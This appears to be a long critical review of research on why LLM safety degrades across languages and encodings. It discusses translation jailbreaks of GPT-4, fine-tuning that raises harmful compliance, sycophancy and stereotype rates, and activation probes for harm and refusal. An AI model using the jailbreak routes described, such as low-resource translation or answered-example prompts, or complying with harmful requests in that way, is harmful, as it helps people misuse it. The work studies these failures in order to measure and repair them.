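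But the damage from fine-tuning can depend on the prompt template, the fixed text around each question. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on school maths using one template. The model then gave harmful replies to 46.4% of harmful requests in the same template, compared with 8.1% in a different one. Before the training, the rates were 4.8% and 2.8%. Every request was in plain English, so a failure to understand can't explain the difference.

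Llama's result in the invented form looks similar. The model had seen thousands of requests in that form and had answered all of them, so it may have learned to always answer requests written that way. More recent work makes this more plausible. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that misbehaved after fine-tuning did better on standard tests after extra harmless training, but still misbehaved in settings that resembled the earlier fine-tuning. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training on examples that were all appropriate in their own context raised misbehaviour in another. On questions of gender equality, the rate rose from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%.

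Llama may have complied because its original safety training did not carry over to the new encoding, or because the lessons in that encoding taught it to comply there. Either would be a failure of safety disposition in a model that can read the encoding, so the study still separates such failures from inability to understand. We would expect a model that picks up an encoding during pretraining, without lessons in which every request gets an answer, to be just as unsafe only if the first explanation is right.

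The prompt-taught models give some evidence that harmful replies can rise without any change to a model's weights, since theirs rose to 11% and 28% with harmless examples. But a prompt full of answered questions can also push a model towards answering, and Nikolić and colleagues used a version of this as one of their methods for getting past refusals. A cleaner control would give a model the same harmless examples in an unfamiliar plain-English layout and then test harmful requests in that layout. Training on ordinary text wouldn't teach the new form, which is why Li and colleagues reject it as a control, but it would show how much of the harm comes from the lessons.

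### Sycophancy and stereotypes

Besides refusal, the study measures sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user's stated opinion. Sycophantic answers rose from 52.0% in plain English to 68.7% in the new form for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 56.0% to 70.3% for GPT-4.1 mini. Another test, BBQ, asks questions about people from different social groups, such as whether a janitor or a professor did better at school. The right answer is that this can't be determined from the text. Gemini chose the stereotyped answer 2.0% of the time in plain English and 15.7% in the new form, while GPT-4.1 mini's rate rose from 7.3% to 28.7%.

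Li and colleagues take this as a sign that good behaviour in general carries over to a new form less well than skill does. Poorer reading could explain part of it. A model has to read the BBQ passage carefully to notice that it doesn't contain the answer, and a model that picks up only "janitor", "professor" and "school" may answer from the usual associations of those words. Random guessing wouldn't explain the whole rise, because with three answers to choose from, Gemini would have had to guess on more than 40% of the questions, which doesn't fit its other scores. But if its misreadings all leaned towards the stereotype, misreading about 14% of the questions would be enough.

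Sycophancy is harder to explain as guessing, because choosing at random between agreeing and disagreeing would move the rates towards 50%, and they moved away from it. Still, the user's opinion may be the easiest part of a long prompt to understand. Both models had also seen harmful examples in the new encoding, which may have affected more than their refusals.

BBQ can help test whether poor reading explains the result, because some of its passages give enough information to answer the question and others don't. If a model answers the first kind correctly in the invented encoding but chooses the stereotype on the second, its problem is bias. The published results cover only passages that don't give enough information to answer.

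## Harmful requests translated into low-resource languages

Researchers can control how much a model has seen of an encoding they invented, but not how much it has seen of Zulu or Javanese. Models learn some of these low-resource languages from the little text in their training data, and companies rarely say how much of that text they collected. Translation may also change the meaning of a request.

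### GPT-4 in twelve languages

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench into twelve languages, sent them to GPT-4, and translated the replies back into English. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests when they were written in English. The figure usually quoted for low-resource languages is 79%.

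The 79% figure pools four languages, counting a request as a success if GPT-4 complied in any of them. No single language came close to that rate. Pooling is a sensible way to estimate what an attacker willing to try several languages could get, but it compares four attempts at each request with one attempt in English.

| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear | Complied, leaving out unclear replies |
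|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 76% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 49% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 47% |

The four languages average 35% individually. If success in one language were unrelated to success in the others, pooling them would have given 84%, so much of the 79% comes from having four tries. It is fairer to compare the 79% with the study's other pooled rates, which were 21.9% for four languages with a moderate amount of text, such as Thai and Bengali, and 11.0% for four with plenty, such as Italian and Arabic. The effect of low-resource languages is therefore real, but smaller than a jump from 1% to 79% suggests. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), compares the 79% with a figure of under 15% for high-resource languages, but the 15%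 applies to each language separately.

Yong and colleagues used the three labels from the 2023 study of encoded requests. The replies they labeled "unclear" include endless repetition, a description of what a virus is instead of advice on spreading one, and a reply in which the model took "script" to mean a stage play. Sometimes GPT-4 only named the language or translated the request into English. A correct translation would show that it had understood at least the words.

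Leaving out the unclear replies moves Hmong from third place to first, because GPT-4 hardly ever refused in Hmong but usually failed to produce anything useful. The last column of the table is still only a rough guide to the model's safety disposition. The annotators counted a reply as a refusal if it said the model didn't understand the language, so some of the refusals may be comprehension failures.

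GPT-4 gave on-topic harmful help with more than half of the Zulu requests, which it could hardly have done without understanding them. The same version complied with only one of the 520 requests in Base64. Yong and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added protection against Base64 requests; if so, it didn't extend to Zulu.

### Harmful and irrelevant replies as separate rates

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, also translated AdvBench requests, and had GPT-4 sort the replies into harmful, harmless and irrelevant. A harmless reply was one that recognised the request and declined it. They then calculated two rates:

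harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + harmless)

following rate = 1 − (irrelevant / all replies)

The following rate stands in for the probability that the model understands a request, and the harmful rate for the probability that it complies once it has understood. In nine high-resource languages, GPT-4's harmful rate was at most 2% and its following rate at least 98%. In nine low-resource languages, the harmful rate ranged from 25% to 38% and the following rate from 65% to 82%. The averages are 30% and 74%, which means that about 22% of all replies in those languages were harmful. (The paper's introduction gives 35% and 80%, both higher than the averages of its own results.)

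Both factors got worse, but the changes affect the total in opposite directions. This is clearest in the tests of Llama 2 7B, where Shen and colleagues compared the base model, which was only pretrained, with the chat version that Meta trained for safety. The last column is approximate because it multiplies the two average rates.

| Model and languages | Harmful rate | Following rate | Harmful share of all replies |
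|---|---|---|---|
| Base, high-resource | 77.4% | 33.0% | 26% |
| Base, low-resource | 80.4% | 24.8% | 20% |
| Chat, high-resource | 35.6% | 90.8% | 32% |
| Chat, low-resource | 57.0% | 36.8% | 21% |

The chat model has a higher harmful rate in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, although it looks safer in them if you read only the last column. The gap in harmful rate between the two groups was only 3 points before Meta's training and 21 points after it, which is good evidence that the training changed the model's disposition less in languages it reads poorly.

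The researchers then tried to close the gap by training the base model on safety examples translated into all the languages. Fine-tuning on good answers cut the rate of harmful answers by 20 points in high-resource languages and by 10 in low-resource ones. They also tried using a reward model, which learns to pick the better of two answers and then guides the training. It picked correctly 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, about the same as chance.

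This complicates the distinction between comprehension and disposition. A model that reads a language badly will learn little from safety lessons in it, so poor comprehension can cause a poor disposition. Shen and colleagues trace the problem to pretraining, but their direct test of that idea is weak. A version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining had a harmful rate 2.4 points lower in low-resource languages, and also 2.4 points lower in high-resource ones. (Neuwinger's team had much more success with multilingual safety training in 2026, on newer models.)

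### A statistical model with a term for language

Item response theory comes from the study of exams. A student's percentage score depends on both the student's ability and the difficulty of the questions. The theory separates these two factors by placing students and questions on one scale. A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the chance rises the further ability exceeds difficulty.

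*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applies this to refusals. The students are language models, the questions are harmful requests, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer. The team used MultiJail, a set of 315 requests in English and nine other languages, and collected ten replies to each version from 61 model configurations, about 1.9 million in total. The configurations are 16 models run at up to four settings of randomness, so they are not 61 independent models.

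The probability of a safe reply is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% for 0, 88% for 2 and 12% for −2.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's general robustness |
| δ | The model's extra strength in this language (negative if it is weaker) |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ | How much harder this language makes requests in general |
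| τ | How much harder this language makes this particular request |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

Suppose a model has a robustness of 1.2, and a request has a hardness of 0.2 and an α of 2. In English, the probability of a safe reply is σ(2 × 1.0), or 88%. In a language with a γ of 0.5, it falls to σ(2 × 0.5), or 73%. If this request also has a τ of 1 in that language, perhaps because of an odd translation, the probability is σ(2 × −0.5), or 27%.

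A γ of 1.5 and a τ of zero would also give 27%. To tell these cases apart, the researchers chose 40 "anchor" requests that seemed to behave most alike across languages and held τ close to zero for those requests. They also used a statistical assumption that pulls most other values of τ towards zero. In simulations, this method of choosing anchors worked well when there were few gaps, or when gaps made some requests harder and others easier. When half of the requests had a gap and every gap made the request harder, 60% of the chosen anchors had one, which is worse than choosing at random. So if translation makes most requests harder, the split between γ and τ is unreliable.

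### Models that were weakest in English

Twenty-two of the 61 configurations gave unsafe replies more often in English than in any other language, including the low-resource ones. These included all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. When Zhang and colleagues kept one setting per model, six of the 16 models showed this pattern.

Most of the effect comes from Grok, whose unsafe rate was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, so a few requests could change which language has the highest unsafe rate.

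The team repeated the analysis on requests from another benchmark, XSafety. *All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced XSafety, had reported that all four models tested were less safe in every other language than in English. This time 22 of 53 configurations were weakest in English, including eight GPT configurations that had not been weakest in English on MultiJail. The number of Grok configurations weakest in English fell by eight. Whether a model is weakest in English therefore depends on the requests as well as the model.

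Grok might have looked safer in Bengali because it understood less. To check, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini to find replies that showed a failure to understand, and it flagged 2.2% of replies overall. Removing these replies raised Grok's unsafe rate in Javanese to 16.1%, still about six points below its rate in English. But the researchers told GPT-4.1 mini to treat every refusal as genuine, so this check would have missed any refusal Grok gave without understanding the request.

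If Grok complied equally often in English and Bengali with the harmful requests it understood, it would have to misunderstand about 44% of the Bengali requests for its compliance rate to fall from 22.0% in English to 12.3% in Bengali. That is hard to believe of a large commercial model, so Grok is probably more willing to help with harmful requests in English. Testing its Bengali on harmless questions would settle the matter better than this rough calculation.

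### What the language term measures

The researchers estimated γ entirely from whether replies were safe, although the paper's name for it, "global language processing difficulty", sounds like a measure of comprehension.

If models read a language well but their safety training doesn't extend to it, they give more unsafe replies and γ rises. But γ falls if they refuse requests because they can't read the language, since those refusals count as safe replies. If every model in the example above blindly refused 98% of the time, γ would be about −1, and the language would count as easier than English. Incoherent or irrelevant replies don't affect γ directly, because the analysis treats them as missing data. Only 0.7% of the replies were invalid or missing here, but with small open models the analysis could discard much of the evidence of misunderstanding.

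γ measures how much less safe the replies are in a language, whatever the reason. It could still vary with how well the models understand each language. Testing this would require asking the same models harmless questions in the same ten languages and comparing their loss of accuracy with γ.

The result on held-out languages doesn't answer this either. Zhang and colleagues fitted the model to nine languages and predicted the safety of replies in the tenth. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe reply gets a higher predicted probability of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5, and their model scored 0.875. It scored the same without τ, and γ could not have been estimated for a language left out of the fitting. The predictions must therefore depend mainly on the estimates of how robust each language model is and how hard each request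 is.

Predictions based only on each model's average safety rate scored 0.701. The comparison didn't include each request's average across the other languages, which might have scored closer to 0.875. The test does show that a model's robustness and a request's hardness carry over well to a new language. In a separate test on randomly chosen replies, predictions based only on the language scored 0.529, barely better than guessing.

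### Labels from native speakers in Nigeria

Anyanwu and colleagues tested their six models in Yoruba and in Nigerian Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English. All the models except GPT-4o mini understood Pidgin better than Yoruba. Two native speakers of each language read the replies, 2,160 in all, and a third person settled disagreements.

For English and then Pidgin, the table shows the share of requests that got a harmful reply and the share that the model understood. The last column is the first share divided by the second.

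| Model | English, harmful / understood | Pidgin, harmful / understood | Harmful per understood request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% / 68% | 48% / 52% | 88%, 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% / 98% | 12% / 98% | 13%, 12% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% / 50% | 23% / 55% | 36%, 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% / 74% | 31% / 68% | 22%, 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% / 82% | 46% / 50% | 41%, 92% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% / 99% | 28% / 87% | 13%, 32% |

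Qwen's results are the clearest evidence of a weaker safety disposition. It understood 87% of the Pidgin requests, yet it gave harmful replies more than twice as often as in English. Gemini understood both languages equally well and was no less safe in Pidgin, so the weakness isn't inevitable.

Aya 101, trained on 101 languages including Yoruba, shows the opposite pattern. Its harm rate fell from 60% in English to 25% in Yoruba, but its comprehension fell from 68% to 28%. When it understood a request, it complied about nine times in ten in all three languages. Its harm rate was therefore lower in Yoruba almost entirely because it understood fewer requests. Aya refused very few requests, so curt refusals can't have distorted its comprehension scores much, though they probably did distort GPT-4o mini's.

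### Bangla insults

Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, asked five models to explain Bangla insults. In the basic test, a student says someone called him a certain word and asks what it means. Annotators recorded whether the model explained the word correctly and whether the reply repeated it.

Across five conditions, the share of correct explanations ranged from 64.0% to 94.7%. In four of the five, the share of replies that repeated the word stayed between 85.5% and 96.2%. The paper concludes that understanding an insult and refraining from using it are separate abilities in these models.

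The 30-point range in comprehension combines results from two lists of words. The 64.0% comes from 501 expressions that the models discussed as a language expert, while the other conditions used 53 expressions and an ordinary question. On the shorter list, comprehension ranged from 76.2% to 94.7%. The 76.2% came from words with spaces between the letters, where repetition also fell, to 68.7%. Habib and colleagues attribute that fall to garbled input rather than caution. This is reasonable, but without that condition the range of comprehension narrows to 11 points.

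The measure of harm is a bigger problem. Repeating a word while explaining it is not harmful compliance, since any dictionary entry does the same. A model can also copy a word it doesn't understand, so repeating one doesn't depend on comprehension the way giving instructions for a crime does. We should therefore expect the two rates to move separately, as they did.

On the longer list, four of the five models refused to discuss some graphic sexual insults, but all five correctly explained several words that dehumanise a social or religious group. A failure to understand therefore can't explain why they didn't refuse to discuss those words. This pattern suggests that the models react more to explicit vocabulary than to the meaning of an insult, though answering an educational question about a slur may well be the right response.

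### Mistranslation as a rival explanation

Suppose a translator turns a harmful request into a harmless one, and the model understands the translation correctly and answers it. The model had nothing to refuse, but a grader who has only the English original may judge the reply off-topic and blame the model's comprehension, or judge it helpful and blame the model's safety training.

Yong and colleagues didn't investigate how many of the unclear replies came from bad translations. The reply about a stage play, for example, could have come from a poor word choice by Google Translate or a misreading by GPT-4. Shen and colleagues used a fairly small translation model in both directions and acknowledge that its errors may have affected both of their rates.

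Zhang and colleagues examined translation quality most closely. Native speakers rated 945 MultiJail translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable faults, 11% in all, even though human translators had produced them. One Bengali translation turned a request about hot-wiring a car into a question about warming one up. The τ for that request was 8.2, the second-largest gap in the study, and the judge marked 57% of the replies as unsafe.

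Errors like this explain some of the extreme cases but little of the general pattern. Six of the 50 largest gaps involved severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. Across all the requests, translation quality accounts for only about 1% of the variation in τ.

That 1% doesn't entirely rule out poor translation as a cause. If a translator does badly throughout a language, the effect is counted in γ, because τ covers only what is specific to each request. No native speakers rated the translations into Swahili or Javanese, the two languages with the largest share of requests that had become harder. For those languages, the researchers relied on automatic scores, which agreed only modestly with human ratings in the languages where both were available.

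This objection applies less to the Nigerian study. A native linguist corrected the Yoruba translations, and a native speaker produced the Pidgin ones without software. Bad translation therefore probably doesn't explain why Qwen failed to understand Yoruba or why it complied more often in Pidgin.

### Telling refusals from failed replies

XL-SafetyBench generates requests in each country's own language instead of translating them from English, and native speakers choose among them. It covers ten languages with moderate to large amounts of text, so it provides little evidence about languages like Zulu. Its most useful measure here is the "neutral-safe rate", the share of replies that are neither harmful nor relevant. This rate, the attack success rate and the rate of proper refusals add up to 100%.

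Choi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.81 between the attack success rate and the neutral-safe rate across the 27 country-specific models. Models with fewer harmful replies tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent ones. Choi and colleagues note that the correlation is partly arithmetic, because a reply can't be counted in both categories. If none of the models ever refused, the correlation would be exactly −1 regardless of what they understood.

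The comprehension explanation is also more convincing because the ten leading international models had neutral-safe rates close to zero, so any low attack success rates among them came from refusals. Claude Opus 4.6's attack success rate of 3.3% on the French requests is therefore much better evidence of a safety disposition than CroissantLLM's 8.0%. CroissantLLM's figure also excludes 100 of its 450 replies, mostly because of technical failures.

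The benchmark also includes everyday tasks with a culturally sensitive detail, such as a plan to throw away bread in Turkey. These tasks have no harmful purpose, so a model has little reason to refuse them. The country-specific models that engaged least with these tasks also tended to have the highest neutral-safe rates on harmful requests, with a correlation of −0.71. A model that gives irrelevant answers to both harmless and harmful requests probably has trouble with the language or the length of the prompt.

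## Whether models register harm internally when they do not refuse

A model's reply often doesn't show whether the model failed to register the harm in a Swahili request or registered it and answered anyway. Researchers who run an open model themselves can also examine the numbers it computes from the request before it generates a reply.

### Directions and probes

A model processes text in a series of layers. At each token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation, which has 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5 7B. If we treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point, we can check whether harmful requests produce points in a different region from harmless ones.

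The simplest method is to average the activations for a set of harmful requests (μ_H), average those for a set of harmless ones (μ_N), and subtract:

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

Dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. This v is a direction, pointing from the harmless average towards the harmful one. A request x with activation h(x) then gets a score:

s(x) = h(x) · v

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. A high score means the request resembles the harmful examples.

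A probe is a simple classifier that works on activations. The score above, combined with a cut-off, is one example. Researchers usually evaluate probes by AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC in the multilingual safety study. Here, AUROC is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, and guessing would give 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmful requests in English score about 8, harmless ones score about 2, and the model refuses anything above 5. If the scores in another language are about 4 and 0, AUROC is still perfect, but the model refuses nothing.

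A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information that separates the two sets. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers change the activations while the model is running. They can remove the direction or add more of it:

removing: h ← h − (h · v) v

adding: h ← h + λv

If an activation has two numbers, (3, 1), and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 2.6. Removing the direction leaves (1.44, −1.08), which scores 0. Adding the direction to the original activation with λ = 2 raises the score to 4.6.

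If removing a direction from a model's activations stops it from refusing, the refusals depended on something along that direction. If adding the direction makes the model refuse, the later layers can still turn that signal into a refusal. But adding it can't show that the model had registered any harm in the input, because the researchers supplied the signal.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

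*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a model refuses harmful requests much less often without the few markers that chat software adds after the user's message. Perhaps the decision to refuse forms at these markers, after the model has read the request.

To test whether models register harm even when they do not refuse, researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the instruction. They focused on the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, accepted harmful requests lay closer to other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they lay closer to other accepted requests. Refused harmless requests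 lay closer to other harmless requests at the first position and to other refused requests at the second. The activations therefore seem to reflect harm at the end of the instruction and whether the model will refuse at the end of the prompt.

A difference of means at the first position gives a harmfulness direction, and one at the second gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in the slides by Zhao and colleagues. But adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things.

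Zhao and colleagues asked the model to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

The change to "Certainly" is good evidence, because a push towards refusal would be unlikely to produce that word. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because "No" can also express refusal. In another example from the slides, about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No". The model is unlikely to have decided that bombs are harmless, so the direction was probably just promoting the word. When a reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raised a related point on the forum LessWrong, the research team replied that the direction may work shallowly, by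 producing refusal words directly.

Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high, and retraining a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal. So a model can register harm and still comply, at least in English.

### Refusal and harm scores in 23 languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, by Aziz, Hanif and Koto, applies this idea to translated requests. They tested three open models in ten high-resource languages, seven medium-resource ones and six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba), grouping the languages by their share of a large collection of web text. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests.

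On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in low-resource languages. The last column of the table gives the harm gap (the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones) before and after a repair that Aziz and colleagues designed.

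| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource | Low-resource harm gap, before / after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 13.5% | 15.3 / 42.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% | 60.1 / 79.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 5.9% | 26.6 / 41.5 points |

Aziz and colleagues take the low refusal rate on harmless requests as a sign that the models still answer ordinary questions and fail only on safety. But their automated judge counts garbled and irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so a model that understood nothing could also have a low refusal rate. Qwen's results in Amharic are close to this pattern, with refusals of 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones. In Yoruba, it refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it seems to have reacted more to the language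 than to the harm.

The internal evidence is better. Aziz and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction from the ten high-resource languages together and removed it from the models as they answered in those languages. At the most sensitive layer, refusals of harmful requests fell almost to zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so refusal in those languages depends on this direction.

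They then used the same direction to score requests in the other languages. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them, even where the model seldom refused. Harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, as in the made-up example with scores of 4 and 0. Adding the direction restored many of the missing refusals, but low-resource languages needed a larger λ than high-resource ones.

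Adding the direction to every request would make a model refuse harmless ones too, so the repair is selective. A small classifier, trained on high-resource activations and adjusted with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, decides which requests are harmful. The method adds the direction to those and removes it from the rest. The amount added is the distance between two points in the high-resource scores:

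λ = (75th percentile of harmful scores) − (25th percentile of harmless scores)

Across the six low-resource languages, refusals rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests but only from 9.9% to 12.7% for harmless ones. Without the target-language examples, the method helped Qwen and Gemma but reduced Llama's harm gap from 26.6 to 19.0 points.

Among the harmful requests that still got no refusal, the classifier had missed the harm in 94% of Gemma's cases. In 68% of Qwen's cases, the classifier had detected the harm and the method had added the direction. Qwen's Amharic results were the most extreme, with the classifier flagging 83.6% of harmful requests, yet 52.1% of all harmful requests still getting no refusal. Adding the direction more strongly might have worked, or Qwen may write Amharic too badly to produce a recognisable refusal, which would make the failure partly a language problem.

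The name "harmfulness direction" is also a problem, because the direction may measure how close the model is to refusing as well as how harmful it takes the request to be. Aziz and colleagues take the direction from the final token, where Zhao and colleagues locate the refusal signal, and choose the layer where removing it does most to stop refusals. If the direction does partly measure refusal, a low score would mean that the model started towards a refusal but fell short, which still fits the claim that the failure is in acting.

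The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. The abstract claims only that a complete absence of harm information can't explain many of the failures, which is reasonable if the AUROC measures harm.

### How wording flatters a probe

The harmful requests in this dataset come mostly from AdvBench and two similar sets, and the harmless ones come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The two groups differ in much more than harm. For example, all AdvBench requests end with a full stop, unlike most Alpaca instructions, so a classifier that looked only at the final character would separate the groups almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, therefore had to strip the punctuation before testing any probes.

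The way an instruction ends can also affect scores along a direction read at its last token, the position that Zhao and colleagues recommend. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the instruction's last token explained the scores along such a direction in 71 of 75 training runs.

Word choice gives probes a stronger cue. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on standard harmful and harmless sets and got accuracies above 98%. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95%. They then had GPT-4o make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, for instance by changing "bomb" to "bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions so that they no longer sounded like the originals, the probes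 classified most of them correctly, so they had apparently learned to recognize the wording of AdvBench and similar sets.

A probe can do badly on look-alike requests even when the model contains the information the probe needs. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes on 70 pairs of requests about the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the usual comparison to between 0.701 and 0.860. But new probes trained on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models tested.

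### The look-alike test in nine languages

*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) argues that Aziz and colleagues made the comparison too easy. Balani and Panda trained probes on English activations and tested them in nine other languages, first on AdvBench against Alpaca and then on XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous. A classifier that used only prompt length had an AUROC of 0.688 on the first comparison and 0.534 on XSTest, so length is less useful for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones there.

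The table shows AUROC for the easy comparison, then for the look-alikes, in six of the ten languages.

| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 / 0.997 | 1.000 / 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 / 0.993 | 0.989 / 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 / 0.931 | 0.999 / 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 / 0.791 | 0.977 / 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 / 0.786 | 0.983 / 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 / 0.561 | 0.912 / 0.547 |

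On the easy comparison, Qwen's results closely resemble those of Aziz and colleagues. On the look-alikes, the probes still work in French but are much less accurate in Telugu and Swahili, and in Amharic they do little better than guessing. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself gets worse in low-resource languages, and that resetting a threshold therefore can't fully fix the problem.

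Balani and Panda describe the 200 "harmful" prompts as safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones, which would make both halves of the test harmless. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes 250 safe prompts and 200 contrasting prompts that are clearly unsafe. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) becomes one about killing a person. The numbers match, so Balani and Panda probably used the right labels and described them wrongly.

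Translation is a more serious worry. A fifth of XSTest's safe prompts depend on English words with two meanings or on figures of speech, such as "killing time". A word-for-word translation of that phrase into Telugu could turn a harmless question into a strange or even violent one, making its "harmless" label wrong. Balani and Panda used a small, 600-million-parameter translation model, which is more likely to make such mistakes in languages it has seen little of.

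The translations were checked by translating them back into English and measuring how many short strings of letters matched the original. By this measure the Telugu and Vietnamese translations are about equally good (68.6 and 67.6), but Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. Generally poor translation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the larger drop in Telugu. The check doesn't rule out the problem with idioms, because a phrase translated word for word can come back as the same English phrase and get a perfect score.

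Another possible cause is the tokeniser, which in Qwen splits Telugu into about eight tokens for every English word, compared with about one for Mandarin. When Balani and Panda controlled for translation quality, a language's resource tier still predicted the loss of AUROC, with a partial correlation of 0.70 in Qwen (p = 0.04). When they also controlled for the number of tokens, the correlation fell to 0.28 (p = 0.47), and Aya showed a similar change. Nine languages are too few for this result to show that tier doesn't matter, and heavy splitting may be one way that a lack of training text harms a model. Splitting alone doesn't cause a large loss, since Qwen uses slightly more tokens per word for Hindi than for Amharic, but its AUROC fell by 0.069 in Hindi and 0.416 in Amharic.

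Balani and Panda also used different layers for the two comparisons, picking the one that worked best in English for each. In Qwen, this was layer 13 of 28 for the easy comparison and layer 23 for the look-alikes. Part of the drop could come from the later layer being less similar across languages. Scoring both comparisons at both layers would show whether it does.

Finally, the probes were trained only on English. Given Schwarz's result, a score of 0.79 in Swahili may mean that Qwen represents the difference between killing a process and killing a person in a way that an English probe detects poorly. Balani and Panda have shown that the high AUROC on easy comparisons is weak evidence that a model recognises harm, but not that Qwen fails to recognise it in Swahili or Telugu. The evidence for a missing signal is strongest in Amharic, where both models scored close to chance.

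Aziz and colleagues tested their repair on harmless requests from Alpaca, so its low rate of wrongful refusals may not hold for harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question in Swahili about how to kill weeds.

### Whether the signal reaches refusal

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, avoided two of these weaknesses. They made a harmless counterpart for each of 385 AdvBench requests by swapping only the harmful phrases, which kept length and sentence structure the same. They trained a separate probe in each of 18 languages. In the 13 languages with more text, including Swahili, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.85 in three open models. For Yoruba and Zulu, it approached chance in the later layers.

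The Swahili result supports the idea that an English probe misses information that is present. But the pairs still differ in the words that carry the harm, such as "inciting violence" and "encouraging peace", so a probe could do well just by recognising a few such words.

Ifebi and colleagues argue that models represent harm in the middle group of languages, but that too little of the signal lies along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. They think that in the lowest-resource languages the representation of harm breaks down too. If they are right, the refusal mechanism is intact but gets too little input. That fits the finding by Aziz and colleagues that adding the refusal direction restores many refusals, but Ifebi and colleagues measured activations without changing them.

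Some of the paper's results fit this account badly. If models fail to refuse because the harm signal feeding refusal is too weak, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. The two signals were positively correlated across languages in Qwen (0.53) but negatively correlated in Aya (−0.79) and Llama (−0.68), where languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal.

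They also point out that the harm directions for English and the lowest-resource languages are almost perpendicular, at 85° to 90°. But two directions can be separated by a large angle and still both carry information about harm. Llorente-Saguer computed harm directions from activations at different tokens in the same layer of the same models. The directions were about 73° apart, and both separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.91.

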